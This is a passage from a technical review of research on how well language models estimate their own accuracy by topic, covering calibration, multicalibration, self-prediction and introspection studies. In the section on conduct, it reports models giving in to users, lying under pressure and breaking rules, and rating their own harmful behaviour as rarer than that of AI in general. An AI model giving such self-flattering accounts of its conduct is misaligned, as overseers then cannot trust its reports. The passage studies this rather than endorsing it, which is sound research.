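When Kim and Moon asked a model about "a typical vision-language model" instead of itself, its replies identified the task that was harder for it in 59% of cases, compared with 52% when it was asked about itself. The models had a little information about what is generally hard but did not use it when estimating their own accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that telling a model to play an expert raised its estimates and telling it to play a layman lowered them, while its accuracy hardly changed.

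A topic's name may also not indicate how hard the questions are. In the quizzes by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 82% of high school chemistry questions correctly, 57% of college ones and 38% of expert ones. If someone asks it how good it is at chemistry, any of these figures could be the right answer. An estimate may look overconfident only because the model based it on an easier test. Showing the model example questions reduces this problem, although two examples can hardly represent a whole benchmark.

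Some apparent topics cover more than one ability. Kim and Moon checked whether different benchmarks for the same task ranked the models alike. The two benchmarks for resisting visual hallucinations ranked them differently, so Kim and Moon left that task out of the scoring. A model that does well on one and badly on the other has no single accuracy to predict for that task.

Broad topics can make estimates look better than they are. When Yin and colleagues merged their 20 subjects into four broad categories, the CBF score for giving every topic the same estimate rose from 0.908 to 0.965 for GPT-5.4. Merging averaged out some of the differences between subjects, so a single estimate missed by less. CBF scores from studies with different sets of topics are therefore not comparable unless each study also reports the score for giving every topic the same estimate.

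## How calibration on answers and knowledge of topics are related

Kim and Moon got some information about a model's weak topics by averaging its confidence over a few of its answers. How informative such an average can be depends on whether the model's confidence is calibrated within each topic or only over all topics together.

### Overall and within-topic calibration

Suppose a model answers 100 history questions and 100 chemistry questions and gives 80% confidence to every answer. It gets 95 of the history questions and 65 of the chemistry questions right. Since 160 of the 200 answers (80%) are right, the model is perfectly calibrated overall. But it is 15 points underconfident in history and 15 points overconfident in chemistry. Its average confidence is the same in both topics, so it doesn't show that chemistry is the weaker one.

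*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) describes a more realistic case. A model could be underconfident about US state capitals and overconfident about citations for theorems in functional analysis, yet perfectly calibrated on the two together.

Within-topic calibration rules this out. It requires that, for every topic t and every confidence level p the model uses there,

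P(right | confidence = p, topic = t) = p

The model's average confidence in a topic must then equal its accuracy there. To see why, split the topic's answers by confidence level:

accuracy in t = Σ P(confidence = p | t) × P(right | confidence = p, t)

This holds for any model, because it only adds up the right answers level by level. If the model is calibrated within the topic, the last factor is p, so

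accuracy in t = Σ P(confidence = p | t) × p = average confidence in t

Suppose the model gives 90% confidence to 50 of its chemistry answers, of which 45 are right, and 40% to the other 50, of which 20 are right. Its accuracy and average confidence are both 65%.

A model's average confidence on a topic can match its accuracy even if its confidence in individual answers is poorly calibrated. Suppose a model gets six of ten questions right, with a confidence of 0.5 on each right answer and 0.75 on each wrong one. Its average confidence is (6 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.75) / 10 = 0.6, exactly its accuracy. But it is more confident in every wrong answer than in any right one, so AUROC is 0. Someone who rechecked four of the least confident answers would find no errors. Detommaso and colleagues call the weaker property, in which only the averages match, group-conditional unbiasedness.

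A model can be calibrated within each topic without being able to distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones there. If the first model gave 95% to every history answer and 65% to every chemistry answer, it would be calibrated within both topics, but its AUROC in each would be 0.5. On the two topics together its AUROC would be 0.73, because most of the errors are in chemistry, where its confidence is lower. A good AUROC on a mixed test may therefore show only that a model is less confident in its weaker topics.

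A model that can correctly estimate its accuracy on each topic can always achieve within-topic calibration by giving that accuracy as its confidence in every answer on the topic. However, it may not use its estimates this way.

Averaging also requires the model to answer sample questions first, so it cannot provide an estimate in advance. But if confidence is calibrated within the topic, a small sample is enough and nobody has to mark it. In the chemistry example with confidences of 90% and 40%, the average confidence over 25 answers would typically miss the true accuracy by about 5 points. Marking the same answers and counting the correct ones would typically miss by nearly 10, because single outcomes vary more than calibrated confidence does. However, checking whether confidence is calibrated within a topic requires marking some answers from it.

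### Multicalibration

Real topics overlap. A question about the discovery of oxygen belongs to both history and chemistry, and may also belong to broader groups, such as questions that require a date. Multicalibration means confidence is calibrated, within some tolerance, in each of many such groups at once.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea to make predictions about people fairer. Its example is a lender that gives every member of a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that probability matches the community's average repayment rate, the lender is calibrated for the community as a whole but will still refuse the members who would repay. The paper therefore requires calibration in every sufficiently large group that a chosen class of simple rules, such as combinations of a few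 attributes, can pick out.

The correction algorithm starts with a set of graded answers and the groups each one belongs to. In the version that Detommaso and colleagues describe, it first rounds each answer's confidence to a fixed grid. For every combination of a group and a confidence level, it then squares the gap between accuracy and confidence and multiplies that by the combination's share of all answers. It picks the combination with the largest product, shifts the confidence of those answers by the gap, and repeats until the error in every group is within the tolerance.

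In the history and chemistry example, each topic contains half the answers and has a gap of 15 points, so both products are 0.5 × 0.15² = 0.01125. The algorithm raises confidence on history answers to 95% and lowers it on chemistry answers to 65%. Each step reduces the Brier score by 0.01125, so together they lower it from 0.16 to 0.1375. When groups overlap, correcting one can miscalibrate another, and the algorithm may have to return to a group it has already corrected. It must eventually stop because, apart from small rounding losses, every correction lowers the Brier score on the graded answers.

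Some combinations contain only a handful of answers, so the algorithm can fit noise. To guard against this, Detommaso and colleagues developed an improved version that pools all answers above or below a given confidence level, rescales their confidence instead of shifting it by a fixed amount, and stops when the Brier score on a separate set of answers no longer improves.

They tested these methods on four small models, now several years old, with P(True) as the starting confidence. A language model sorted the questions into groups by answering yes-or-no questions about each one. The researchers measured calibration in 16 MMLU topics as the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The table gives the mean of their figures over the 16 topics.

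| Correction | Squared calibration error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.091 |
| One rescaling for all answers, ignoring groups | 0.027 |
| Basic multicalibration | 0.041 |
| Multicalibration with safeguards | 0.023 |

Most of the improvement came from correcting the overall level of confidence. A single rescaling that ignored groups reduced the typical calibration gap from about 30 points to 16. Basic multicalibration did worse than this rescaling, and the improved version did only slightly better. The best method reduced the gap to 15 points. These models were badly miscalibrated everywhere, so correcting by topic could add less.

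### How many graded answers it takes

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) establishes how the number of graded examples needed in the worst case grows as the target error shrinks. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, plain calibration with an error of at most ε takes about 1/ε² examples, while multicalibration takes about 1/ε³ if the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks. Halving the error therefore requires four times as many examples for plain calibration and eight times as many for multicalibration. Plain calibration needs fewer examples because a constant forecast can satisfy it, so estimating one average is enough.

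For a fixed list of groups, the requirement still scales as 1/ε², although each additional group can raise it substantially. Because a question can be in or out of each group, k overlapping groups divide the questions into as many as 2^k cells, and estimating the accuracy in every cell is sufficient. Twenty topics that don't overlap make only 20 cells, so a developer with a short, fixed list of separate topics can avoid the worst case.

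These guarantees weight each group's error by its size, so they allow large errors on rare topics. If a topic makes up 1% of the questions and confidence there is 50 points too high, its weighted error is only 0.005. A developer who cares about that topic has to collect graded answers on it separately.

Multicalibration is also an odd way to find out which topics a model is weak in, because anyone with enough graded answers from each topic to run the algorithm could just count how many are right. Its benefit is better confidence estimates for individual answers. The knowledge of topics is in the correction the developer fitted, not in the model.

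### Correcting by reasoning instead of by topic

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, asked whether a correction could improve calibration by topic without using topics. They had Qwen3-8B answer questions from four benchmarks and write out its reasoning, and they used P(True) as the starting confidence. A larger model, Gemma4-31B, then read the reasoning for each answer and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, treated two or more answers as plausible, or revised an earlier claim. Each of these ten questions defined a group for the multicalibration algorithm.

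For comparison, the researchers ran the same algorithm on topic groups, which they made by clustering questions with similar meanings. They also applied ordinary recalibration, which ignores groups. The table shows the average squared calibration error within topics, measured on answers they had not used for fitting.

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.106 | 0.216 | 0.115 | 0.274 |
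| Ignoring groups | 0.011 | 0.027 | 0.022 | 0.041 |
| By reasoning | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.032 |
| By topic | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.009 |

Again, correcting the overall level accounted for most of the improvement. Correcting by reasoning brought a further gain on all four benchmarks, although on MMLU it was no larger than the margin of error. This gain was well over half as large as the gain from correcting by topic on MMLU-Pro and TriviaQA, but only about a quarter as large on PopQA, a set of short factual questions.

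This seems to be because signs of doubt mean much the same thing in different topics. The researchers examined answers with a starting confidence of 90% to 100% in six MMLU topics. In all six, the correction that ignored groups left confidence too high when the reasoning expressed uncertainty and too low when it did not. Fixing that error in every topic lowers confidence most in the topics where the model's reasoning expresses uncertainty most often.

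A model's reasoning can also help identify answers on which it is badly miscalibrated, even when it is well calibrated on the topic as a whole. After the correction by topic, answers about computer security with confidence between 70% and 80% had an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But only 50.0% were right when the reasoning had treated several answers as plausible, compared with 90.6% of the rest. Overconfidence in the first group and underconfidence in the second had cancelled out.

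The improvement in topic calibration depended on which model assessed the reasoning. When Qwen3-8B answered the ten questions about its own reasoning, the error within topics was 0.013 on MMLU and 0.030 on MMLU-Pro, slightly worse than with the correction that ignored groups. On PopQA, the result was as good as with Gemma. The MMLU and MMLU-Pro results weaken the idea that a model could improve its topic calibration just by examining its own reasoning.

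Corrections by reasoning carried over to new material better than corrections by topic. When fitted on MMLU, the correction by topic worsened the Brier score on PopQA from 0.382 to 0.468, while the correction by reasoning improved it to 0.245. Corrections fitted on PopQA's own questions did much better, scoring 0.125 by reasoning and 0.114 by topic. A correction by reasoning fitted on PopQA slightly worsened the Brier score on MMLU.

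### Where confidence discriminates best

These corrections all concern the level of confidence in a topic. Topics can also differ in how well confidence separates right from wrong answers. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) measured this for 33 models. Each model answered up to 1,500 MMLU questions, 250 from each of six groups of subjects, and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. The figures below come from the paper's corrected second version, because the first treated 980 missing confidence values from one model as stated values of 50.

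| Group of subjects | Mean AUROC | Best group for | Worst group for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 models | 0 models |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 | 5 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 | 9 |
| Humanities | 0.688 | 4 | 4 |
| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 | 8 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 | 7 |

The models' confidence best separated right answers from wrong ones on applied and professional questions, which include law, medicine and accounting. The models also got these questions wrong most often, with an average accuracy of 82.8%. They were most accurate in the humanities, at 92.2%, but their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well there. Knowing a model's accuracy by topic therefore doesn't tell a user where its confidence is most useful for finding errors.

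The applied group's lead was statistically reliable over every other group except factual recall. The differences among the other five groups were not reliable. Cacioli suggests that applied questions often depend on a specific fact that a model either has or lacks, while formal reasoning can reach a wrong answer through plausible steps. The study didn't test this explanation.

Part of the lead may instead come from pooling subjects, which raised AUROC from 0.5 to 0.73 in the history and chemistry example. If models are less accurate and less confident in law than in medicine, for instance, combining the two raises AUROC without better discrimination within either subject. When Cacioli calculated AUROC for each subject separately, applied subjects did not rank significantly higher than formal and scientific ones. This fits the pooling explanation, but with only seven applied subjects, the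 comparison could easily have missed a difference.

The atlas provides little information about any single model. Cacioli split each model's questions into random halves and compared its pattern over the six groups in one half with its pattern in the other. The median correlation was only 0.16. AUROC is unstable when there are few errors, and strong models make few. Half of the 198 combinations of a model and a group had 20 errors or fewer. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the widest gap between groups, with an AUROC of 0.889 on applied questions and 0.485, slightly below chance, on natural science. The intervals for those two figures do not overlap, but the model had answered only 981 of the questions, and picking the widest gap among 33 models favors gaps that chance has enlarged.

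A model's ability to discriminate also does not carry over from one test to another. In *Screen Before You Interpret*, Cacioli (2026) rescored an earlier experiment in which 20 of the same models answered 452 two-option questions on tasks such as selective attention and reasoning about other people's beliefs. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it. In 15 of the 20 models, withdrawals tracked errors better than chance, but how well they did so was unrelated to the model's AUROC in the atlas (rank correlation −0.07). Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers, yet its stated confidence on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.765. Gemma 3 12B's withdrawals tracked its errors, but its AUROC was 0.505. The two tests used different questions and measured confidence in different ways, and either difference could explain the mismatch.

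### Whether better answer confidence would make topic knowledge redundant

A model's accuracy on a topic seems to reveal a risk of error that its confidence in single answers cannot, because a model with a misconception can be confidently wrong every time. A user who knows that the model gets only 70% of chemistry questions right has a reason to doubt its chemistry answers, however confident they are.

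One could reply, using the derivation above, that if a model's confidence were calibrated within chemistry, its average confidence there would already match its 70% accuracy, and a separate estimate for the topic would add nothing. On this view, topic knowledge only compensates for miscalibrated answer confidence, and developers should fix the miscalibration instead.

Suppose a model answers 100 chemistry questions. It gives 95% confidence to 80 answers, of which 60 are right and 20 come from misconceptions. It gives 50% to the other 20, of which ten are right. Its accuracy is 70% but its average confidence is 86%, so knowing its accuracy on the topic would show that it is overconfident by 16 points on average. Lowering the 95% to 75% brings average confidence down to 70%. The topic's accuracy then gives no reason for further adjustment, so the reply is correct as far as this example goes.

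But the 75% figure comes from graded chemistry answers. The correction builds that information into each confidence figure, so a separate statement about chemistry is unnecessary. It also can't identify the 20 misconceptions, which still have the same confidence as the 60 right answers. Topic knowledge has the same limitation, since it shows how many errors to expect but not which answers are wrong.

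Answer confidence could make topic knowledge redundant without using it only if confidence were lower on the misconceptions themselves. Results from Fedorova and colleagues suggest that topics can be nearly redundant for one small model, Qwen3-8B, on some benchmarks. Once they had corrected its confidence based on its reasoning, adding topic groups lowered the Brier score by only 0.001 or 0.002 on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and TriviaQA. Topics helped more on PopQA, where the model got 21% of questions right. Adding them lowered the score from 0.125 to 0.109 and halved the calibration error in the worst topic. Perhaps the model often recalled a wrong fact without any sign of doubt in its reasoning, but the researchers did not test this.

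Newer models make fewer confident errors, but they may still be confident in the ones that remain. Cacioli examined how newer models did on questions that their predecessors in the atlas had got wrong with at least 70% confidence. Gemma 3 27B had made 321 such errors, and Gemma 4 31B answered 83% of those questions correctly. On the ones it still got wrong, its confidence was less than three points lower on average.

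Claude Opus 4.5 seemed more cautious than Opus 4.1. Average confidence fell from 89% to 81% on the questions both models got wrong, but it also fell from 86% to 78% on the questions that Opus 4.5 now got right. The newer model was less confident across the whole set, but still slightly more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

Answer confidence may have missed some errors entirely in the experiment where models could keep or withdraw their answers. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that 17 of the 20 models got all six deliberately misleading questions wrong, kept every answer, and bet that each was right. The later correction to the scoring concerned a different part of the test. But when nearly all models disagree with the answer key, the key or the grading may be at fault, and the released data do not include the models' responses to these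 questions.

The argument for topic knowledge is therefore strongest when that knowledge comes from graded answers. A model that forecasts its own accuracy in chemistry will probably also overlook any misconception that nothing in its internal state marks as wrong. It could still forecast correctly if it had read how similar models perform in chemistry or had a record of its own graded answers, like the ones that improved models' estimates in Kim and Moon's tests.

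An estimate of how well a model knows a topic would still be useful even if the model's confidence in each answer were perfectly calibrated, because answer confidence is available only after the model has answered a question. Someone deciding whether to give a model chemistry work, with no sample questions to try it on, can only use an estimate for chemistry as a whole.

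## Knowledge of oneself or of what is hard for every model

A model can correctly forecast its accuracy on a topic without knowing anything specific to itself. Suppose it forecasts 90% in geography and 60% in formal logic, and scores exactly that. If other models score about the same, it may only have learned from its training text that logic is hard for language models. If other models score 60% in geography and 90% in logic, the same forecast is much better evidence of self-knowledge.

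Self-specific knowledge concerns a model's deviation from what its overall level and the topic's shared difficulty, the part common to all models, would lead one to expect. Researchers use three controls to look for it:

- Other models' measured accuracy. If a model's forecasts add nothing to the average score of other models on each topic, they show no self-specific knowledge.
- The same question about AI in general. Researchers replace "you" with "a capable AI assistant" and see whether the replies predict the model's accuracy equally well.
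- Other models' answers about themselves. If GPT's account of GPT predicts Claude's scores as well as Claude's account of Claude does, Claude's account contains little that is particular to Claude.

Kim and Moon's partial correlations, which showed at most slight self-specific knowledge in vision models, rely on the first of these controls.

### Accuracy by subject

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, applied all three controls to text models. They tested six small and mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each once with reasoning off and once with it set to low. One of their nine tests measured accuracy on 20 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They used 34 subjects to choose prompts and kept the other 23 for a single final evaluation. The table shows how well each source's predictions correlated with a model's accuracy across those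 23 subjects, averaged over models.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the subject | 0.06 |
| The model, about AI in general, from the same description | 0.10 |
| The model, about itself, with the questions shown | 0.43 |
| The model, about AI in general, with the questions shown | 0.40 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves, with the questions shown | 0.62 |
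| Other models' measured accuracy | 0.83 |

Given only a description of each subject, the models could barely predict which subjects they would do worse in. This suggests that models' poor ranking of their own topics is not limited to Kim and Moon's image tasks. Asking models to choose between two subjects raised the correlation to 0.29, so the question format matters somewhat.

Seeing the questions helped much more, but it helped almost as much when the model was predicting how AI in general would do. The models' predictions about themselves also correlated nearly as strongly with other models' accuracy (0.40) as with their own (0.43).

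Two figures in the table make the controls look better than they are. The 0.62 comes from averaging several models' predictions, which cancels some of their errors. The 0.83 comes from models that answered the same 20 questions per subject, so it partly reflects whether those questions happened to be hard, which no one could predict from a description of the subject. Comparing 0.83 with 0.43 is fairer, and that gap is still large.

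Blandfort and Pawar also asked the six smaller models about one another by name. When the models predicted accuracy from descriptions of the subjects, their predictions had an average correlation with actual accuracy of 0.16 for themselves and 0.15 for the other models they were asked about. Llama 3.3 70B predicted its own accuracy with a correlation of 0.07, while the other five predicted Llama's with correlations between 0.29 and 0.50.

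When the prompt included the questions, models' predictions of their own accuracy had a correlation of 0.41 with their actual accuracy, compared with 0.21 for predictions about other models. But a model's predictions about another model correlated more strongly with its own accuracy (0.28) than with the other model's (0.21). Reading the questions probably triggered some of the processing the model would use to answer them, which influenced its prediction no matter which model the prompt named. The prediction would then contain information about the model making it, but the model does not use this as information about itself. The advantage for self-predictions nearly vanished on the 23 subjects kept for the final evaluation.

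### How much there was to know

A test can detect self-specific knowledge only if models differ in which topics they find hard. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the variation in a model's accuracy across topics is specific to it:

self-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's accuracy and other models' average accuracy. The noise ceiling c is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach when each score is based on a limited number of questions. For example, if r is 0.83 and c is 0.85, the share is about 0.05. For accuracy on MMLU subjects, the estimated share is about 0.04.

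If a model's own deviations from shared difficulty account for 4% of the variance, a model that knew only the shared difficulty of each subject would reach √0.96, or 98%, of the ceiling, and perfect knowledge of its own deviations would add the last 2%. Knowing only those deviations would get it to √0.04, or 20%, of the ceiling. The lack of a self-specific advantage on MMLU is therefore weak evidence that models lack self-specific knowledge, because such knowledge could hardly have improved their predictions.

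The correlation of 0.06 is still a failure, but of a different kind. The models poorly predicted the 96% of the variation that they share with other models. Either they lack information about which subjects are hard for language models, or their forecasts don't use it.

Kim and Moon's vision tests left more room for self-knowledge than MMLU did. After allowing for models' overall levels, individual models' deviations from the shared pattern made up nearly a third of the remaining variation. Some of that is noise, but a near-zero result on these tests is still stronger evidence against self-knowledge than one on MMLU. The share also depends on which models researchers compare. A model trained on very different text from the rest would probably deviate more.

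### A flattering bias in reports about conduct

Blandfort and Pawar's other eight tests measured behavior such as giving in to a user who wrongly disputes an answer, lying under pressure or breaking a company's rules. A model's reports about such behavior differ from its estimates of its ability because an accurate report can be incriminating.

On six tests where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models estimated their own rate to be 15 percentage points lower, on average, than the rate for AI agents in general. When they saw the test material, the difference was 9 points. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the final results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they planned in advance.

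Models' tendency to rate themselves more favourably than AI in general does not always make their self-reports less accurate. One test offered more points for an answer that the model believed was wrong. Given a description of the test, models underestimated how often they would choose that answer by 2 percentage points on average, but their estimate for AI in general was 31 percentage points above their own actual rate. For accuracy on MMLU subjects, models rated themselves 7 percentage points higher than AI in general but were still underconfident, with estimates 8 percentage points below their actual scores.

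### Confidence in single questions

The same problem affects pre-answer predictions. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to predict with a yes or no whether they could solve each question in six benchmarks before attempting it. Moran and Whiting use "individuated metacognition" to mean a model's specific ability to assess its own chances on a question, beyond any signal it shares with other models and without relying on an attempt at the question.

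Moran and Whiting first examined whether models say yes to the same questions. Ordinary correlations can understate this agreement. Suppose one model says yes to 90 of 100 questions and another says yes to only 50, all among those 90. Their answers correlate at only 0.33, although both models may rank the questions by difficulty in the same order and differ only in how readily they say yes. They therefore used tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each model rates difficulty on a continuous scale and applies its own threshold for saying yes. They then checked how much of the variation a single common factor could explain.

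On SQuAD, a set of factual questions asked here without the source passages, one factor explained about 55% of the variation in confidence. One factor also stood out on the MMLU-Pro and LegalBench tests, though less clearly. No single factor stood out in mathematics and scientific programming, but the statistical model fitted those data poorly, so Moran and Whiting treat these results as exploratory.

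The models' shared sense of difficulty was not especially accurate. On SQuAD, the difficulty they collectively expected of a question had a correlation of 0.59 with its actual difficulty. The correlation was 0.23 without the questions that nearly all models got right or wrong, or that they nearly all agreed about in advance.

A second test compared models in pairs. If confidence reflects individual ability, a model that predicts it will solve a question should do better on it than a model that predicts it won't. Moran and Whiting measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 0 when differences in confidence are unrelated to differences in performance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The average was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems.

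Even these small values are not necessarily evidence of self-specific knowledge. A model that always answers no and always fails will fit the pattern perfectly when paired with a better, more confident one. When Moran and Whiting kept only pairs with similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on five of the six benchmarks.

They also shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping each judgement with its result. This preserves how well a model's confidence tracks its own success but removes any difficulty shared across models. The shuffled data usually produced a higher τ than the real data. Without shuffling, different models tend to be confident and succeed on the same questions, so the few cases where their confidence differs are not very informative.

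The exception was the MATH competition problems, where τ stayed at about 0.07 even between equally accurate models. Many reasoning models were solving the problems while deciding whether they could. The effect was concentrated in pairs of one reasoning and one non-reasoning model, with a median of 0.129, and was not significant in other pairs.

Moran and Whiting's title claims somewhat more than their method supports. Two models may both answer yes when one estimates its chance of success at 60% and the other at 95%, and the pairwise test then treats them as equally confident. The results rule out a large self-specific signal in yes-or-no answers, but models may have a finer signal that such answers don't convey.

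### Models trained to predict one another

Training can reveal knowledge that prompting does not. *Generalized Correctness Models* trained models to predict from an MMLU question alone whether a particular target model would answer it correctly. Each model learned from the past results of its target, which was either itself or another model. The table shows the AUROC on new questions for two models of similar size.

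| Predictor | Predicting Qwen2.5-72B | Predicting Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 |

Qwen predicted Llama's success slightly better than Llama did. The paper concludes that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness, and it found no consistent advantage for self-prediction in other model families or without training. It emphasises prediction accuracy, which is less informative here. Qwen predicted its own results with 83.1% accuracy, but it gets 83.5% of MMLU right, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate.

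The AUROC figures may show a very small advantage for models predicting themselves. Qwen led Llama by 0.031 when both predicted Qwen and by 0.006 when both predicted Llama, so each model did relatively better on itself. Two pairs of smaller models show the same pattern, with differences of 0.018 and 0.010. However, two reported runs of Qwen2.5-7B predicting itself gave 0.719 and 0.730, so differences this small could be noise.

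When the predictors also saw the target's response, knowing the subject mattered more than being the same model as the target. Qwen then predicted Llama's correctness with an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.788 when Llama predicted its own. Training on other models' results also helped. Qwen3-8B predicted its own correctness with an AUROC of 0.867 after training on the results of eight models, including its own, compared with 0.835 after training on its own results alone. The joint training used about eight times as many examples, so the gain may come partly from having more data.

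### Signals that models don't report

Similarity between models, which weakens Blandfort and Pawar's null result, can also hide a signal inside a model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (*Masked by Consensus*, 2026) trained probes to predict a model's correctness from its internal activity at the end of a question, before it answered. They compared these with probes that predicted the same model's correctness from another model's internal activity. Over all questions, the probes that used the model's own activity had no consistent advantage.

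But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. On those questions, anything that predicts one model's success predicts the other's equally well. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On three factual datasets, the target's own activity gave better predictions for all three main models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The gain closed only about 5% of the gap between the best rival probe and a perfect score, and there was no gain in mathematics.

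This comparison puts the rival probe at a disadvantage. If another model's activity partly reflects whether that model will succeed, that information favors the wrong prediction on every question where the two models' results differ. The gain is therefore a poor guide to how much a model's own activity would help in practice. The result is still evidence of a private signal, because the disadvantage exists only if a model's internal activity contains information about its own success.

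The difference between facts and mathematics is plausible because whether a model remembers a particular fact depends on its training, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on the problem. It also fits that Kim and Moon found more self-specific information in token probabilities than in the models' stated estimates.

Models may also fail to use information in their own reasoning when judging whether they can solve a question. Moran and Whiting trained a simple classifier to predict this from features of the question and of the model's reasoning about whether it could solve it, such as the number of words like "maybe". On legal questions, the classifier's AUROC was 0.788, while the model's own yes-or-no judgements, averaged over 20 attempts, scored 0.474. Part of the classifier's advantage came from the question features, which scored 0.662 alone. The classifier also learned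 from graded answers, which the model didn't have.

### The case for introspection

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, provide the best-known evidence that models have privileged access to facts about themselves. They count a model's correct statement about itself as introspective if a stronger model, given the first model's training data, would not make it. One of their examples, "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication", could be introspective, but probably isn't if the training data contained many corrections of the model's multiplication, because another model could then draw the same conclusion.

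Their experiments tested simpler facts, such as what the second character of a model's response to a prompt would be, or whether it would answer with an even or odd number. The model had to predict this without writing the response first. Before training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After GPT-4o was trained on its own behaviour, its accuracy on new datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, though both were trained on the same facts about Llama. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed accordingly.

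Binder and colleagues failed to get the same result on more complex tasks, such as predicting features of a long story. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) offers similarity as another explanation for such effects, since models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones and every model is most similar to itself. In its experiments on language, which controlled for similarity, models had no special advantage in predicting themselves.

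*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models predict their own behavior better than other models do because they can draw on the concepts they have learned, but that this doesn't show they are aware of their own processing. For a user, the mechanism matters less than whether a model's predictions about itself are right where it behaves differently from other models.

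Two later studies support different conclusions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had models explain their answers and tested how much the explanations helped other models predict the original model's behavior. A model's own explanation helped more than an explanation from a model of another family that had given the same answer. This held for every family tested, including Gemma 3, which had no hidden reasoning to draw on.

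In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) built a benchmark of nine kinds of question about a model's own behaviour, including how likely it is to answer a question correctly. They scored models by their improvement over a simple rule, because a model whose answer changes in only 5% of cases could score 95% by always predicting no change. Reinforcement learning improved the total score in three model families. But on one kind of question, a trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than a trained Llama model did. A different pair, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, showed an advantage for self-prediction.

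Blandfort and Pawar suggest why introspection might work for a model's next response but not for its accuracy on a topic. A model may already represent a feature of its next response while processing the prompt, so training can teach it to report that feature. Its accuracy in contract law, for example, is a rate over many questions, and no single run through the network computes it. When they trained four models on records of each model's own behaviour, self-predictions improved on similar material but not broadly. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so a model's self-predictions could partly describe how it behaved before training. The explanation of why introspection might fail for topics is untested, but it fits the evidence that self-specific information appears mainly when a model starts working on particular questions.

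### Whether humility requires self-specific knowledge

Suppose a model does as well as the average of other models on 19 of 20 topics. On the twentieth, three-digit multiplication, the other models average 95% and this one gets 45%. If it forecasts its own accuracy on each topic to be the other models' average, its mean absolute error is only 50/20 = 2.5 percentage points. These forecasts would look excellent on nearly any summary measure, but a user who relied on the model for multiplication because of its forecast would get more wrong answers than right ones.

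One could argue that the model is still humble. A witness who doubts their own identification of a suspect because they know people often misremember faces they saw briefly shows humility without any special insight into their own memory. Similarly, a model can recognise its limits by knowing the limits of systems like itself. On 19 topics, this gives the right answer for a good reason.

The objection is that the forecast would have been 95% whether or not the model had the gap. Such a forecast describes a class of models, and it is correct about this model only to the extent that this model is typical. That is a fair reason not to call the forecast self-knowledge, but the forecast can still be useful, and making it isn't arrogant.

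Topic-level epistemic humility, as defined here, requires a model to judge correctly where it is unreliable. Knowledge of what is hard for similar models is enough on the 19 ordinary topics, but on multiplication the model needs information about itself. It can get this information without introspection. In Binder and colleagues' example, a model that has learned from corrections that it is bad at multiplication has no privileged access to that fact, but it can warn the user. A record of its graded answers would work equally well.

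A model without such a record can at least state what its forecast is based on. It could say, "Models like me usually get about 95% of these right, but I have no results of my own." That meets the standard in DeVilling's account of humility because it claims no more than the model's evidence supports, whereas "I get 95% of these right" would claim too much. But users still wouldn't learn from the careful version that the model is weak at multiplication, so they wouldn't know to avoid using it for that.

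Gaps specific to one model may still be harmful even though the self-specific share on MMLU is small. The share is an average over subjects and models, so a single large gap in one model barely changes it.

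## Selective prediction and abstention

Selective prediction means answering only some questions so that the answers given are more often right. The model's estimate of its own reliability, or a developer's measurement of it, can determine which questions to decline. Either the model says "I don't know", or a filter outside the model withholds an answer the model has already written.

### Coverage and risk

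Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, describe such a system as two functions. The function f produces an answer to a question x. The selector g equals 1 if the system gives that answer to the user and 0 if it abstains. Usually g just compares a confidence score with a threshold. Two numbers then describe the system:

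coverage = P(g(x) = 1)

risk = P(f(x) is wrong | g(x) = 1)

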